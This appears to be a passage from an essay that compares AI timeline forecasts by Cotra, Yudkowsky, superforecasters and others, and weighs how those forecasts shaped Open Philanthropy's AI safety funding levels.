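Others had expected AI sooner still. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an exercise he ran there in 2017, in which he and seven colleagues drew their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. MacAskill remembered that around that time close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected AI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

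Their recollections largely refute the charge against Oxford. They somewhat strengthen the charge against Open Philanthropy, because they show that careful people it knew and listened to had made better forecasts three years before Cotra published hers. One reason those forecasts had little public influence may be that the people who made them kept quiet. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous.

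Forecasters outside that circle did much worse. In 2020, Cotra predicted that a company would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and only $300 million in 2050.

Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it secretly wanted to hear. He claimed that a group it had hired gave AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A reader checked the forecasting tournament's report and found that the forecasters had put the chance at 5% or more. Open Philanthropy had also not specifically funded the tournament. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress, because its own staff did. Yudkowsky conceded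 that the forecasters might have been even worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy.

### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

One commenter doubted that Cotra's predictions had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022, he guessed that progress from ChatGPT would take surprisingly long and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which implies a median of about 2028. He was partly joking both times, but the commenter saw no reason to judge jokes more leniently than a report of more than a hundred pages.

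The commenter estimated that Cotra's 2050 date for transformative AI corresponded to about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if such an AI arrives before 2037. The commenter thought this 55% likely, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say many wrong things, and that he had told Cotra neither of them knew. The commenter objected that Yudkowsky had in effect taken a side, because he had repeatedly attacked the 2050 estimate but had hardly ever criticised people who expected AI within two or three years. Yudkowsky said he disliked people trading timelines at all and had privately winced at the title *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo told him that the team would probably have changed the title if he had objected, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might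 have been wrong not to.

The earlier forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued more broadly against relying on Yudkowsky, because he had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career without obviously learning from the failures. That is a good reason not to have given him control of the budget, but it does little to defend Cotra's date, since whether the date was too late doesn't depend on who criticized it.

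### Berger and the pace of progress

Several people in the thread pointed out that nobody can yet call either set of estimates wrong, because neither transformative AI nor catastrophe has happened. The economist and forecaster Matthew Barnett still doesn't expect AI that meets Cotra's definition until around 2045. The world economy is nowhere near growing by 20% a year. In a later dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Cotra gave a median of 13 years for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Kokotajlo gave four and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, gave 40.

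The evidence since then has favoured the shorter estimates. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. According to Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, that length appeared to be growing faster than before, and METR was struggling to keep measuring it because models could already do so many of its tasks. New models were also reaching benchmark scores much sooner than most superforecasters and subject experts had predicted. METR's tasks come from software, and success on them is an imperfect guide to performance in the rest of the economy, but progress this fast would be surprising if Cotra's original median were right.

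Berger cited these trends in the letter when he conceded that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had thought that AI progress would not necessarily slow, but on some level he had expected it to. He now saw continued fast progress as more like the default than an aberration. He had asked Claire Zabel, a senior colleague, to build a team to work on the possibility that little time was left. He also noted that investors inflate bubbles by extrapolating from recent growth.

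Berger's admission has little bearing on the early AI grants, because Karnofsky was in charge of those. It matters more for the period after July 2023, when Berger became sole chief executive and technical safety giving stayed low. He has blamed the slow pace in 2024 on hiring and on disappointing earlier grants. Expecting AI progress to level off soon could well have made both problems seem less urgent, though he has not said that it did.

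### Bad estimates or a bad division

Yudkowsky's charge could be correct without counting against worldview diversification. A funder can divide its money by a sensible rule and still give AI too little because it put the wrong numbers into the rule. Karnofsky's 2018 plan allowed for such errors, since its fairness agreements would have moved money to the long-term future if the risks turned out larger than anyone had expected. Dickens instead thinks the division was wrong in principle, an objection that would stand even if Cotra's dates had been correct.

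A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the dates mattered. When Karnofsky worked out in 2023 how fast to spend the longtermist money, he considered making it last about 20 or about 50 years, which meant spending 8% or 5.5% of the initial capital each year. One reader asked why he had not considered five or ten years. With the same 5% return on investments, a ten-year plan would have allowed spending about 13% a year, which is 1.6 times the 20-year rate and 2.4 times the 50-year rate. At those multiples, the roughly $50 million a year that AI safety received between 2017 and about 2023 would have been $80–120 million a year, without adding any money to the longtermist bucket.

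A higher estimate of the danger would have increased AI funding somewhat. Under Open Philanthropy's default assumption of logarithmic returns, judging AI twice as dangerous would double its funding relative to other longtermist causes such as pandemics. If AI already had two thirds of the longtermist money, its share would rise to four fifths, an increase of only 20%. Open Philanthropy might also have moved money from the other buckets, but in the earlier example of a deal, even a tenfold difference in risk changed the longtermists' budget only from $35 million to $60 million.

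Together these effects might have doubled or tripled the early budget, which would still have left it far below the $351 million of 2025. The calculation also assumes that Open Philanthropy could have found good uses for the extra money. Longtermist work had been short of projects ready to fund, and by the end of 2022 it had received a smaller share of capital than the half Karnofsky had expected to recommend for it. So the size of the longtermist bucket probably didn't limit AI spending in those years. Long timelines made it easier to leave money in the bucket unspent and to put off hiring the people who could have spent it.

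Doubling or tripling the budget would not have satisfied Yudkowsky if the same people had chosen the grants. He thinks much of the research they paid for did harm, and that humanity's prospects "started at 'Dead' and stayed at 'Dead'" through everything MIRI or Open Philanthropy tried.
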